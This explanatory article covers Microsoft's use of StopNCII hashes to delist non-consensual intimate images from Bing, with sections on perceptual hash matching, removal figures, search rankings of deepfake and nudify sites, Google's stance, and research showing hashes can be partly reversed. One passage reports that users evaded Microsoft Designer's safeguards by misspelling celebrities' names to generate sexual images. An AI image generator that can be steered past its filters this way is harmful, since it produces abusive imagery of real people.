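# Microsoft's 2024 posts on intimate image abuse and its partnership with StopNCII

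## What Microsoft announced in September 2024

On 5 September 2024, Microsoft announced that its search engine, Bing, was using digital fingerprints to find intimate images shared without the subject's consent and keep them out of its image search results. Victims make the fingerprints themselves through StopNCII, a free service that a British charity runs. Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, described the arrangement in a company blog post, *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse*, which also explained Microsoft's rules on such images and how to report them.

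These pictures are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate images or video of an adult that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. NCII includes private photographs posted by a former partner and synthetic imagery made or altered with software, including AI, which many people call deepfake pornography. Gregoire wrote that the abuse overwhelmingly affects women and girls, both private individuals and politicians. In sextortion, one form of the abuse, criminals typically draw someone into sexual activity online, record it and then demand money. Men, however, made up 91% of the sextortion victims who contacted the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline in 2024, its manager, Sophie Mortimer, told MPs that November in the hearing published as the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024).

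Before the partnership, victims who wanted their pictures removed from Bing had to find them there and send Microsoft the addresses. Now they could use StopNCII to create a hash of each picture on their own phone or computer, and Bing would look for copies. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which a company can compare with other codes without receiving the file, so the picture never leaves the victim's device.

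Bing uses StopNCII's hashes to delist images, which removes them from its search results but not from the internet. A search engine mostly links to files that other websites host, so a delisted image stays on the site that hosts it, and anyone with its direct address can still open it. A search engine can also demote a page or a whole site, which moves it further down the results without removing it.

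### The charity behind the hashes

StopNCII belongs to SWGfL (South West Grid for Learning), a charity founded in 2000 that has also run the Revenge Porn Helpline since 2015. SWGfL launched the service in December 2021, after two years of work with Meta, the owner of Facebook. David Wright, the charity's chief executive, described StopNCII's origins to MPs in May 2024 (Women and Equalities Committee, *Non-consensual intimate image abuse*, 2024). An earlier Facebook project had required people to upload their intimate pictures to Facebook, which then hashed them. Wright said this took a great deal of trust and that the press coverage did not help. StopNCII also uses hashes, but creates them on the victim's device.

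StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, lists the conditions for using the service. The user must be the person in the image, be over 18 now, have been at least 18 when the image was taken, and still have the file. The image must show the user nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act. Wright describes the problem more broadly than this last condition does. He told the Women and Equalities Committee that an image need not be sexually explicit to be intimate, and that in some cultures a photograph of someone with an arm around another person can have catastrophic consequences.

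A hash is useful only where a company checks for it. At the time of the announcement, StopNCII's partners were Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Bumble, Reddit, Snap, Niantic (the maker of Pokémon GO), OnlyFans, Pornhub, Playhouse and RedGIFs. Most of these are social networks, dating apps or pornography sites, where people upload content. Bing was the first search engine to join, according to SWGfL's *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org*, where Mortimer called search engines "inevitably the gateway for images to be found". In 2025 the service was protecting 2 million images, about twice as many as the year before, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*.

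### How Microsoft got there

By September 2024, Microsoft had been removing NCII from Bing for nine years, but only when a victim asked. In *'Revenge porn'*, a post of July 2015, Jacqueline Beauchere, then the company's chief online safety officer, promised that Microsoft would remove links to reported photos and videos from Bing worldwide. It would also block access to the content itself when someone had shared it on OneDrive, its file storage service, or on Xbox Live. Beauchere acknowledged that removing a search link "doesn't actually remove the content from the Internet". A spokesman told Fortune (2015) that Microsoft would not delete the picture from the storage account of the person who had shared it, but would stop that person from creating a link for others.

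In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on Twitter. 404 Media, in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, traced them to the message board 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people were making such images with Designer, Microsoft's own AI image generator. Microsoft's terms already prohibited this, but users had found ways around the safeguards, such as slightly misspelling the celebrity's name (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft closed that loophole, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had a responsibility to "move fast".

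When an MP raised the episode in November 2024, Gregoire told the Women and Equalities Committee that it was a case "where our safety architecture failed". She said Microsoft had tested the system beforehand and afterwards studied the online spaces where people had worked out how to break it. The partnership with StopNCII does not prevent this kind of failure, because Bing can match a synthetic image only after the person in it has learned that it exists and hashed a copy.

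On 13 March 2024, at an event in Microsoft's New York offices, StopNCII announced that it would adopt a new version of PhotoDNA, donated by Microsoft, that runs on the victim's own device. Microsoft had developed PhotoDNA, an image-hashing technology, with Dartmouth University in 2009, and many companies already used it to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to SWGfL's *StopNCII Announces PhotoDNA Integration and Niantic as New Industry Partner* (2024), the hope was that companies already using PhotoDNA would find it easier to join StopNCII.

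Microsoft was one of these companies, and it had not joined. On 28 March the UK Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee sent its *Letter to Microsoft, relating to tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024) to ask why. It wrote to other technology companies the same day, and by May it had put the question to 16 of them. At the May hearing an MP named Google and Microsoft as companies that had not implemented the hashes and asked Wright whether they could. He said yes. Wright told the committee that its letters had started a number of conversations with companies. It is hard to tell whether the letters influenced Microsoft, since the company had been working with StopNCII before they arrived.

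On 30 July 2024, Microsoft had also made its case to lawmakers in a white paper about protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content.

### What the post contains

Gregoire began by acknowledging that victims, experts and others had told Microsoft that user reporting alone "may not scale effectively for impact" and might not address the risk of people finding the images through search. Victims can report only the images they have found. Eleven days later, in a letter to fourteen US senators, Microsoft (2024) added that dealing with NCII platform by platform makes it hard for victims to tackle the spread of their images.

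Software may not be able to identify NCII without help from victims, because the images can look exactly like lawful pornography. Microsoft told MPs in April 2025 that the two may be indistinguishable on the open web without further information about consent. Someone has to supply that information, in a report or through a hash.

The Bing pilot was Microsoft's response to that concession. Microsoft had been checking image search results against StopNCII's database and had taken action on 268,899 images by the end of August. It is a little unclear when the pilot started. The August count means it was running before the announcement, and in November Gregoire told MPs about removals over the past six months, which would put the start around May 2024. Yet Microsoft's May 2026 post, *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, dates the pilot from September 2024. In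 the same post, Microsoft extended the use of hashes to other consumer services, including OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams, and still described the Bing work as a pilot.

The 2024 post then set out Microsoft's rules. Across its consumer services, Microsoft bans creating or sharing sexually intimate images of a person without that person's permission, including photorealistic images made or altered with technology. It bans content that praises, supports or requests NCII. It also bans intimate extortion, its term for threats to publish NCII, such as demands for money or more images in return for keeping the first ones private. Some products have stricter rules. The code of conduct for Microsoft's generative AI services prohibits creating sexually explicit content, with or without consent. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, allows no nudity, and GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing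 software, bans tools designed for making synthetic NCII.

Reporting to Microsoft directly remained possible, and for an image that nobody has hashed it is still the way to reach Bing. The post set out three steps:

1. The person opens a web form and confirms that the images were shared without consent.
2. The person submits the form with the address of the web page and of the image.
3. Microsoft confirms receipt by email, assesses the report and takes what it considers appropriate action.

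If Microsoft's reviewers agree that a reported image, real or synthetic, breaks the NCII policy, the company removes the reported links from Bing's results worldwide. If the image is hosted on one of Microsoft's consumer services, the company removes access to the image itself.

The post gave no time limit for any of this. When MPs pressed Gregoire in November, she told the Women and Equalities Committee that Microsoft aims to finish a review "in a space of hours", but gave no average. On LinkedIn or in its gaming services, the company can suspend access to an image while reviewers look at it. She said this is not possible in a search index, so a reported image stays findable in Bing until someone has made a decision. She said Microsoft reviews reports before acting because people abuse the reporting system. On average, she said, 50% to 60% of the content that users report is unactionable,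 and some reports come from bots used to suppress a piece of news. She seems to have meant reports of every kind, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people misreport NCII.

People under 18 cannot use the NCII form. Microsoft asks them to report their images as child sexual exploitation and abuse imagery, because sexual images of children are illegal however they are shared, and companies that detect them have legal duties to report them. Gregoire also pointed young people to Take It Down, a service that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children built with technology from SWGfL. (The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, is separate.) Take It Down works the same way as StopNCII. Which service a person should use depends on their age in the picture, so each site asks for it at the start and redirects the user to the other site if necessary.

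Gregoire also mentioned that Microsoft had joined a new working group on image abuse. Three American non-profits formed the group after a White House call to action in May 2024, and they chair it together: the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil liberties online, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims of image abuse. A week after the post, the group published its first product, a set of voluntary principles for technology companies, which Microsoft signed alongside Meta, TikTok, Discord and others. In NNEDV's *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024), Mary Anne Franks, the president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, called the endorsements "a positive signal" and said that the real test would be whether companies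 put effective preventive measures in place.

### How the press received it

Reporters welcomed the news but pointed out that Google had not joined. Engadget, in *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing*, called Google "notably absent" from StopNCII's partners. It noted that Google had its own forms for reporting such images, but said that staying out of one of the few centralised services arguably left victims to recover their privacy piece by piece. Computing, in *Microsoft partners with StopNCII to scrub revenge porn from Bing*, mentioned Google's absence more neutrally. It also told readers that "deepfakes and other non-hashed content" had to go through Microsoft's reporting page, which could leave the impression that StopNCII handles only real photographs. StopNCII also handles deepfakes, as Gregoire's post had said.

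Google's absence mattered because, as Mortimer told the Women and Equalities Committee, it accounts for over 90% of search traffic. Mortimer also said that too many of the helpline's clients find their pictures posted with their full names or where they live. Google explained its absence by saying that a hash doesn't give a search engine enough context to act on. Until Google took part, a woman who had hashed her pictures could expect Bing to stop showing them, but a Google search for her name might still bring them up.

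## The case for matching victims' hashes in search

With StopNCII, a victim can submit a hash of each picture once instead of reporting every new copy to every company. She doesn't need to know where the pictures are, or whether anyone has posted them yet, and she doesn't have to show them to anybody. Every partner company gets the hashes, including companies that join later.

StopNCII is most useful before any images have appeared online. David Wright of SWGfL told the Women and Equalities Committee in November 2024 that his charity built it for people threatened with having their images shared, and that this loss of control can affect them as much as the sharing itself. They can't use a report form because they have no web address to report. For images already online, Wright recommends reporting them to the site, which is likely to be quicker, and also hashing them to stop further copies.

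Search matters because some websites never take anything down. Wright said that sites remove over 90% of what his team reports, and that most of the sites that don't comply are outside Europe. He gave the example of a man with more than 200 victims who was sentenced to 32 years in prison in December 2021. SWGfL had reported 162,000 images that he extorted from them, and almost three years later 4,000 were still online. A search engine can keep such images out of its results even when websites won't remove them.

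Integrating StopNCII seems to take companies a modest amount of work. OnlyFans needed 80 hours of engineering time, according to Wright, though it checks only what its own users upload, and checking a web index is presumably a bigger job. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also supports the method. Its *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) calls hash matching an effective way to detect these images and recommends that certain services use a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

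### One picture, from phone to search results

Suppose a woman's former partner is threatening to post a photograph of her. She opens StopNCII's website, confirms that she is the adult in the picture and selects the file, and her phone computes the hash. She can submit up to 20 files at a time. She receives a case number and a PIN, which are the only way she can access the case again, since the tool keeps no names, email addresses or phone numbers. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, she can then delete the photograph and the hash will still work.

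StopNCII adds the hash to a list that it shares with platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, which compare it with images as people upload them. If the former partner tries to post the photograph on one of these platforms, the platform sends the matching image through its usual moderation, where software or a person checks it against the rules. If it is NCII, the platform tags the hash. The tag shows other platforms that the hash is verified and lets StopNCII count another case in which its service worked. The promise that no stranger sees the picture therefore covers only the hashing, because a moderator may well look at the copy that someone else uploads.

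The images in Bing's results are uploaded to other websites, so Bing can't block them at upload. It compares the hashes with images already in its index and delists the ones that match. Courtney Gregoire of Microsoft told the Women and Equalities Committee that Bing treats StopNCII's hashes as reports of non-consensual images. She said Microsoft could add checks in case hashes of other material had got into the database, but it had "erred on trusting this NGO". She added that things would be simpler if the law made the content illegal and the list a repository of illegal material.

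Microsoft is more careful with hashes of CSAM. Bing compares images that people upload to its visual search with these hashes, and Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's own analysts first review the images behind hashes that non-profits supply. Nobody can do that with a StopNCII hash, because the image stays with the victim. A company can't check the hash until an image matches it, and Google gave a similar lack of context as its reason for not joining StopNCII. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) would have a search engine review the first match on any unverified hash. The search engine could then act on further matches without review if it had enough confidence in the technology.

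### How two hashes match

Perceptual hashing lets Bing recognise the photograph after someone has resized or compressed it. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains the idea with a simplified example. A program shrinks the picture, turns it grey and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each that is darker, which produces a 25-digit hash. A smaller or fuzzier copy has almost the same pattern of light and dark, so its hash is almost the same.

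PDQ, Meta's algorithm, is a more refined version of this. According to the documentation for one PDQ package on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software for the Go programming language, the software shrinks the image, converts it to grey and smooths it down to 64 by 64 pixels. It then describes the result as a combination of waves and keeps the 256 numbers for the broadest waves, which capture large areas of light and dark but not fine detail. Each number becomes a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is above or below the median, and these 256 bits are the hash.

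To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions where they differ and divides by the length. This is the normalised Hamming distance:

δ(x, y) = (1/k) × Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|

Here k is the number of bits and hᵢ(x) is the i-th bit of the hash of image x. The distance ranges from 0 for identical hashes to 1 for hashes that differ in every bit.

If the former partner posts a compressed copy whose hash differs from the woman's in 18 of the 256 bits, the distance is 18/256, or about 0.07. PDQ's specification, quoted in the same documentation, recommends counting two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer, a distance of about 0.12, so the copy matches. If he altered the picture enough to change 60 bits of the hash, the distance would be about 0.23 and the software would miss it.

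Unrelated pictures are normally much further apart than that. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. They wrote that with unrelated images, each bit should be like "tossing a coin", and PDQ's distances did cluster tightly around 0.5, or 128 differing bits. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, and the threshold of 31 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average. Real photographs don't follow that model exactly, and Ofcom warns that very similar pictures of different things can match, because the algorithm compares whole images and doesn't recognise what is in them.

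There is less public evidence about PhotoDNA, the algorithm Microsoft donated. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests because it is a controlled technology and hard to obtain, although they call it the de facto standard for detecting CSAM. A PhotoDNA hash consists of numbers from 0 to 255 rather than single bits, so PDQ's threshold doesn't carry over. Neither of Microsoft's posts on StopNCII gives the threshold Bing uses. A looser threshold would catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches.

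StopNCII's *FAQ* warns users that cropping a picture or adding a filter may prevent a match, and that they need to hash the edited version separately.

StopNCII can match only exact copies of a video, because it uses MD5, a cryptographic hash that changes completely when any part of the file changes. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that altering one pixel is enough to change the hash, and he advises people to hash every version of a video they have. That may not help much, since saving a video again with different settings produces a different file. The *FAQ* suggests also hashing a few screenshots of the video, to cover the thumbnail. For Bing, the screenshots may matter more than the video hash, because the pilot covers image search.

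### The counts

Microsoft gave figures for Bing twice in 2024, but the periods overlap, so the two can't be added together. The latest edition of Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report*, which covers 2025, has no figure for images found through StopNCII's hashes. For NCII, it gives only the number of removal requests, combined across Bing and Microsoft's hosted consumer services.

| Date | Count | Number | Source |
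|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | Images on which Bing had acted in the pilot | 268,899 | Microsoft |
| 6 November 2024 | Images that Bing had taken down in the past six months | Over 350,000 | Women and Equalities Committee |
| 6 November 2024 | Hashes that people had created with StopNCII since 2021 | Over 970,000 | Women and Equalities Committee |
| 6 November 2024 | Matches that StopNCII had recorded | About 22,000 | Women and Equalities Committee |
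| Late 2025 | Images under StopNCII's protection | 2 million, with over 785,000 cases | SWGfL |
| January to December 2025 | Requests to Microsoft to remove NCII | 1,086, of which it acted on 723 | Microsoft |

The removal requests are the best evidence for Microsoft's argument that user reporting doesn't scale. Microsoft received 1,086 requests in all of 2025, while Bing had used hashes to take down more than 300 times as many images in six months of 2024. The comparison is rough because the years differ and one request may cover several images, but neither is likely to explain a gap that large.

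Nobody at the hearing explained why Bing alone had removed about sixteen times as many images as StopNCII had recorded matches across all its partners, so the explanations here are inferences. Bing's removals are probably missing from StopNCII's total. When the committee's chair asked whether Bing could send the addresses of matching images back to StopNCII, Gregoire said Microsoft was still working out the right way to share information. One hash can also match many copies. Gail Kent of Google told the same hearing that 90% of the NCII images people report to Google have duplicates, usually about 30. If Bing's index is similar, 350,000 removals might represent only about 12,000 different photographs. Social networks also mostly check new uploads, whereas Bing began with everything people had posted over the years.

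StopNCII reported 22,000 matches for 970,000 hashes, so at most about 2% of the hashes had ever produced a recorded match. That isn't necessarily a failure, since many people hash pictures that a blackmailer never posts, and doing so may still have reassured them. But the total of two million counts pictures on the list, not pictures that anyone has found or blocked.

None of these figures is an error rate. The usual measures are precision, the share of detected images that are NCII, and recall, the share of the NCII checked that the system detects. The chair asked both companies how many false positives they had, and neither Gregoire nor Kent had a number. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how much NCII Bing's index contains, and the system can't find a picture that nobody has hashed. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) suggests that companies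 look for misses in user reports, complaints and samples of undetected content.

Microsoft publishes more about child abuse images. In 2025 it acted on 645,118 pieces of this content in Bing and found 99.38% of them through PhotoDNA scanning and other proactive measures. It also reports that, on its hosted services, it restored 15.08% of suspended accounts after an appeal. Microsoft could presumably publish similar figures for StopNCII's hashes.

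A count of removals doesn't show whether fewer people are finding a victim's pictures, which is what she most wants to know. A delisted image may have been the first result for her name, or no searcher may ever have seen it. Bing may also still rank the site that hosts it. To measure the effect, Microsoft would have to compare searches for victims' names before and after delisting, which would be difficult because StopNCII deliberately doesn't collect names.

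### The extension of May 2026

When Microsoft extended hash matching to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams in May 2026, it said it would use "validated" hashes. Microsoft doesn't define the word, but it probably means hashes that a platform has already confirmed as NCII. Microsoft has good reason to be stricter with these services than with search, because someone could lose access to their own file after a false match in OneDrive, whereas a false match in Bing hides a link to a page that stays online.

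Microsoft promised to automate removals "where appropriate", to keep human review for reported cases and to give users a clear way to appeal. A hash match isn't a report, so it is unclear whether a person checks the match before Microsoft removes the file. It is also unclear how far the matching extends into private storage. StopNCII's *FAQ* still describes the service as working only on public-facing platforms, and people use OneDrive largely for files they don't publish. A former partner who keeps a picture there may never have shared it with anyone, and Microsoft doesn't explain in its post what would happen to his copy.

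### Whether a hash can reveal the picture

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) showed that hashes can be turned back into approximate pictures. The researchers trained an image generator on 1,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each paired with its hash, and then had it reconstruct other faces from their hashes alone. The reconstructions often reproduced the hair, the shape of the face and some of the background. Judging by eye, the researchers thought PhotoDNA's hashes gave the best likenesses, possibly because they are the longest and so hold the most information. Victims hand over their hashes on the understanding that nobody can do this, and Microsoft's report for 2025 still describes a PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible". The finding is awkward for Microsoft, which gave PhotoDNA to StopNCII to protect victims'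 privacy.

An attacker would first have to get the hashes, either by working for a company that has them or by breaking into one. Each new partner makes the service more useful but also adds another place the list could leak from.

Hawkes and colleagues scored each reconstruction by hashing it and its original and measuring how closely the hashes agreed. Averaged over three hashing algorithms, the mean similarity was 74% for reconstructions from PhotoDNA hashes and 60% for those from PDQ hashes. These scores are less impressive than they sound because two unrelated photographs already agree on about half their bits, as McKeown and Buchanan's coin-tossing comparison implies. Measured with PDQ alone, the means fall to 61% and 55%, and the second is only five points above chance. The best reconstruction in the study scored 73% on that measure, but PDQ's recommended threshold requires about 88%,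 so a PDQ matcher wouldn't have matched any of the reconstructions to their originals.

Hawkes and colleagues argue that a similarity of 50% means the attack recovered half of the image's features, but that can't be right if a random photograph would score the same. Portraits have similar layouts, so two different faces may well match on more than half their bits, and the study gives no score for unrelated faces. The reconstructed pictures are better evidence than the percentages, because a generic face wouldn't have the right hair and background.

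It is uncertain how well the attack would work on the images people actually send to StopNCII. The researchers didn't test images of bodies, though they cite other work in which image generators handle whole bodies well. The face takes up less of a full-length photograph, so the hash probably holds less information about it. But the researchers used a small training set and a graphics card from 2015, and an attacker with more resources would likely do better. Their case study was Take It Down, a service for under-18s that uses PDQ. StopNCII uses PDQ as well as PhotoDNA, so the finding applies to it in principle. "Not reversible" is too strong a claim because a leaked hash might reveal a rough likeness, though the study didn't test whether anyone could identify a person from it.

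Hawkes and colleagues want to keep hash matching. They consider manual reporting time-consuming, retraumatising, and useless to someone who wants to act before the pictures appear. They propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. One list would be the victim's hashes, and the other would be the hashes of everything on a platform. The platform would learn only which of its own images were on both lists, so unmatched hashes would stay secret. No existing protocol suited a service with a charity as intermediary and billions of images on one side, so they planned to design one. It would also have to recognise near matches, because ordinary private set intersection finds only identical entries.

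Until then, they suggest hashing only pictures that are already online or that a person has serious reason to think will soon be posted on a partner platform. Someone facing a blackmailer could meet that condition, but someone hashing old pictures just in case would not. She would have to weigh a small risk of a leak against a small risk that the pictures appear.

The researchers wrote twice to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs Take It Down, between August and December 2023. They had received no reply when they published, and the site hadn't changed. StopNCII's *FAQ* still describes the arrangement the researchers wanted to replace, in which the charity stores the hashes and sends them to its partners. A victim can withdraw her case, but companies that have already received her hashes reserve the right to keep using them.

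## The case that search engines must do more than match hashes

StopNCII can only help with pictures the victim has a copy of, and many victims have none. If someone filmed a woman in secret, or a stranger made a fake nude from her holiday photographs, she can hash the result only after she finds it online. Sophie Mortimer of the Revenge Porn Helpline told the Women and Equalities Committee in November 2024 that the people who make synthetic images are often collectors, who swap them and aren't trying to hurt a particular woman. Of the women who had reported such images to the helpline, 53% did not know the perpetrator. Other women presumably never learn that such images of them exist.

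Even a victim who finds the material may not be able to keep up as it spreads. Nicholas Kristof's March 2024 column in The Salt Lake Tribune, *The online degradation of women and girls*, described the case of Breeze Liu. Someone had recorded a nude video of Liu without her knowledge, and in 2020 a friend told her it was on a pornography site. Other people posted it elsewhere and apparently made deepfakes from it, until at least 832 links led to the material. StopNCII didn't exist yet, and it would have struggled with this case because Liu would have had to find and hash every re-saved version of the video and every fake.

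Critics also object that search engines send people to websites that exist to publish this material, and to "nudify" tools, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Delisting one picture doesn't remove either from search results. Each new picture needs its own hash, and some tools charge as little as $1 a picture, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the research group ISD. ISD estimated that the ten most popular tool sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. About 40 million of those (25%), or roughly 450,000 a day, came from unpaid search results. Improving search rankings wouldn't end the traffic, because over half of all visits were direct and some people must have searched for a tool by name, but it might reduce the number of people who find a tool for the first time.

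### What reporters found in early 2024

In January 2024, NBC News turned off SafeSearch, the filter for explicit results, and searched Google and Bing for the names of 36 popular female celebrities plus the word "deepfakes". Non-consensual deepfake images or links to such videos were among the top results for 34 of the names on Google and 35 on Bing, according to NBC Chicago's summary. More than half of the top results led to one popular deepfake site or a competitor. PetaPixel's *Google and Bing Put AI Deepfake Porn at Top of Some Search Results* (2024) reported that tools for making such images also turned up.

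The search term is the most damaging detail, because "deepfakes" isn't a sexual word. Someone who had read about a fake advertisement featuring a singer might well type it after her name. It also matters that the results were concentrated in a handful of sites, because demoting those sites would have changed most of the results.

But we can learn little from the test about ordinary searches for a woman's name, since every query asked for deepfakes. It covered only celebrities, and people who keep the filter on would have seen fewer explicit results. A difference of one name in 36 is also too small to show that Bing was worse than Google.

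Kristof's own comparison is much weaker evidence. He ran one search on three engines and found explicit videos involving female celebrities in seven of Google's top ten video results, all ten of Bing's and none of Yahoo's. His conclusion that such results aren't inevitable seems right, but he didn't publish the search terms or filter settings, and a stricter default filter at Yahoo could explain the whole difference.

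His better argument is that search engines already treat some searches differently. Someone who asks Google how to kill themselves sees a suicide helpline first. In a 2025 letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, 47 attorneys general, three of them from US territories, extend the comparison to searches about bomb-making, which return mostly encyclopedias, government pages and responsible science. The attorneys general found no warnings when they searched for deepfake pornography or the tools that make it, though they gave no counts.

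The comparison with suicide isn't exact, because people who search for suicide are themselves the ones at risk. Searches for CSAM are a closer comparison, and Bing has shown warnings on those for years, according to Microsoft's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World*. By May 2026 Microsoft had also added notices about NCII, but they tell victims where to report it and don't try to deter anyone from looking. It isn't clear how well deterrence would work. *Think Twice Before You Search*, a study of such warnings, calls the use of search to find these images under-studied.

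### The argument over Bing's ranking

Two months after Microsoft announced its partnership with StopNCII, the MP Samantha Niblett told Courtney Gregoire that Bing's top three results for "deepfake porn" were deepfake pornography sites. Niblett said Google had downranked them and asked why Microsoft hadn't. Gregoire told the Women and Equalities Committee that Microsoft wanted this search to return news reports about the problem and resources for victims, and said, "That was a simple one; we should get it right."

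The committee was still worried five months later. On 2 April 2025 it wrote to Gregoire about Bing and deepfake images, in a letter its publications list calls *Correspondence to Vice President and Chief Digital Safety Officer* (2025). Her reply for Microsoft (2025), dated 25 April, was more guarded than her answer in November. She wrote that Bing returns adult content from the open web when a query shows that someone wants it. SafeSearch removes this content on the Moderate and Strict settings, and Moderate is the default for anyone who hasn't signed in. Microsoft was also taking steps to demote sites with repeated reports of NCII and sites marketed as tools for making deepfake pornography.

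Gregoire did not tell the committee whether the three sites were still at the top. In November she had treated "deepfake porn" as a search that ought to lead to journalism, but in April she started from what the searcher wants, and a person who types those words fairly clearly wants pornography. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* states that Bing assumes people want high-authority results unless they show a clear intent to find something specific. This should help when someone searches for a singer's name followed by "deepfakes", but not when they explicitly search for deepfake porn.

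Gregoire's letter also relied on the difficulty of telling NCII from lawful pornography. That is a real problem with a single photograph on an ordinary pornography site, but much less of a problem with a site that advertises fakes of famous women, because the advertising shows what the site publishes. Microsoft demotes tools because of how their owners market them, and it could presumably do the same with the sites that Niblett found. Demotion also needs less certainty than removal, since people can still reach a site that Microsoft has demoted by mistake.

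SafeSearch hides pornography from people who don't want to see it, but a man looking for fakes of a colleague can switch it off. The default setting may also let more through than the letter suggests. In its 2026 post, Microsoft says that Moderate filters and blurs explicit visuals, and that only Strict also blocks explicit text.

The Women and Equalities Committee published no further correspondence with Microsoft between that reply and February 2026. Later tests of Bing have mostly concerned nudify tools. In *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) searched for three common terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing, using a new account in the UK. Bing did worst, as the first result for each term was a tool, and for one term every result led to a tool.

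Bing did better in a test in November 2025. *A year on* (Lai, 2025) reports that the online safety organisation Internet Matters searched for three phrases on three search engines, with broadband parental controls on and the search filters set to moderate or blurred. For one phrase, the top results on all three engines were articles about the problem rather than tools, much as Gregoire had said they should be. For a near-synonym, eight of the ten results on Bing's first page were tools, as were eight of Google's. For the remaining phrase, Bing returned two tools and Google nine.

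The two tests used different terms and settings, so they can't show how much Bing had improved. The uneven results in November suggest that the companies were handling particular phrases but missing others with the same meaning. Gregoire had warned MPs that people would keep changing how they search. Demoting the tools may not be enough, because searchers can still reach them in one more click through articles that rank the "best" ones. ISD found in 2026 that articles and websites linking to nudify tools were still prominent in the top results of every search engine it examined.

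### Why Google wanted more than a hash

Google did better than Microsoft in Niblett's search, although Google hadn't joined StopNCII. Gail Kent, who runs government affairs for Google's search business, told the Women and Equalities Committee that search engines need more information than social networks do. Google's form asks for the image, the addresses where it appears and the search terms that brought it up.

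Google uses its own hashing system to look for duplicates of a reported image, which saves victims a lot of work because, by Kent's figures, most reported images have many copies. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, told US senators that if a woman reports a picture that appears in a search for her name plus "leaked nudes", Google may also filter explicit results from that search in future. When Google has removed a lot of material from one site, it demotes the rest of that site.

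These measures meet the critics' complaint better than a hash list can, because they also affect pictures that nobody has reported. The form covers more kinds of image than StopNCII, whose conditions exclude a photograph of a woman without her headscarf. Kent said Google lets the user decide what counts as intimate, so a woman could report such a photograph of herself. Gregoire said Microsoft would probably act on such a report too.

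None of this explains why Google couldn't use the hashes as well. Isakowitz was replying to senators who had asked what the technological obstacles were (Shaheen, Scott and colleagues, 2024), but he told them only that Google was in "ongoing conversations" with StopNCII. At the hearing in London, Kent said that Google couldn't tell whether a hash in StopNCII's database represented NCII. The MPs took this to mean that Google wanted to judge whether victims were telling the truth. Kent denied this and said that Google believes anyone who ticks the box for non-consensual images, and that the false positive she had in mind was something like a picture of a portcullis.

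That makes the objection hard to follow. People who use StopNCII also confirm that they are in the picture. Once a hash matches an image in Google's index, Google has the image and the address of the page, and it can see whether the image is of a portcullis. Google lacks only the search terms, and it can remove an image and its duplicates without them.

Microsoft had the same information and decided to trust the charity's list. This was the more sensible choice, though it carried risks. A search engine can't ask the person who made a hash about it, and someone could hash a picture that isn't theirs. Google also handles far more searches than Bing, so its mistakes would affect more people. But that is a reason to review matches before acting on them.

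Some evidence suggests that Google's own measures work, but it comes from Google. In July 2024 the company announced filters and demotions aimed at explicit deepfakes, and claimed that exposure to explicit image results had fallen by over 70%. It's hard to tell what the figure measures. PPC Land's *Google just made removing your explicit images from search way easier* (2026) credits the fall to filters in one place and to the demotion of sites in another. The figure probably covers searches for explicit fakes, which are only part of what a victim might worry about. Repeating NBC's 36 searches would be a simple way to check.

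Demotion based on removals can also miss tools. Victims ask Google to remove pages that show their pictures, but a tool's home page usually doesn't show any. A tool can therefore have millions of visitors and hardly any removal requests. This may partly explain why Google did so badly on one of the phrases that Internet Matters tried. Kent told MPs that keeping such tools out of the results was "still a work in progress".

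### Google's change of mind

On 17 September 2025, Google announced that it would use StopNCII's hashes after all. In *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*, Hunt (2025) wrote that Google would begin using them over the next few months, and that survivors and advocates had told the company it had more to do to reduce the burden on victims. He didn't mention the missing context. Google would use the hashes to find and remove content that "violates our policy", which leaves it free to check a match before removing anything.

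Google wasn't ready to join StopNCII's official list of partners. A spokesperson said the company was still testing the technology and would have to change its processes and infrastructure over time, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). By then, Bing had been using the hashes for at least a year.

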